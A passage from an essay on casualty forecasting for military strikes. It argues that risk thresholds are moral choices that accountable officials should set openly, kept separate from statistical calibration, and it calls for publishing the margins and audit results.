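The average is one. All four numbers come from the same 200 strikes. The designers could not decide which weight to use by collecting more data, because that is a moral choice.

Hiding that choice inside the forecast would be a mistake. The American worksheet already rounds up and uses generous radii. If engineers then add a safety margin and a commander applies a strict limit, nobody can tell how much caution the result contains. Someone may later remove one of the margins without realising that the others were too small.

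A better arrangement would separate the two jobs. Statisticians and independent auditors would calibrate the forecasts as well as they could and state the chance of a very high toll. A defence secretary or minister who answers to a legislature would take legal and military advice and decide how much risk should trigger further review. The rule might be that any strike with more than a 5% chance of killing ten civilians needs a senior commander's approval. The commander would still have to judge each strike under the law, and could refuse one that met the rule.

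The units that carry out the strikes should not set the margin, since they have an interest in a low estimate. The company that supplies the software should not set it either, since it answers to its customer and not to the public. Politicians may also choose badly, as critics say leaders did when they loosened the rules in Somalia and Gaza. The people who live near the targets have no vote in these decisions, which is a good reason to publish the margin and the audit results so that others can argue on their behalf.
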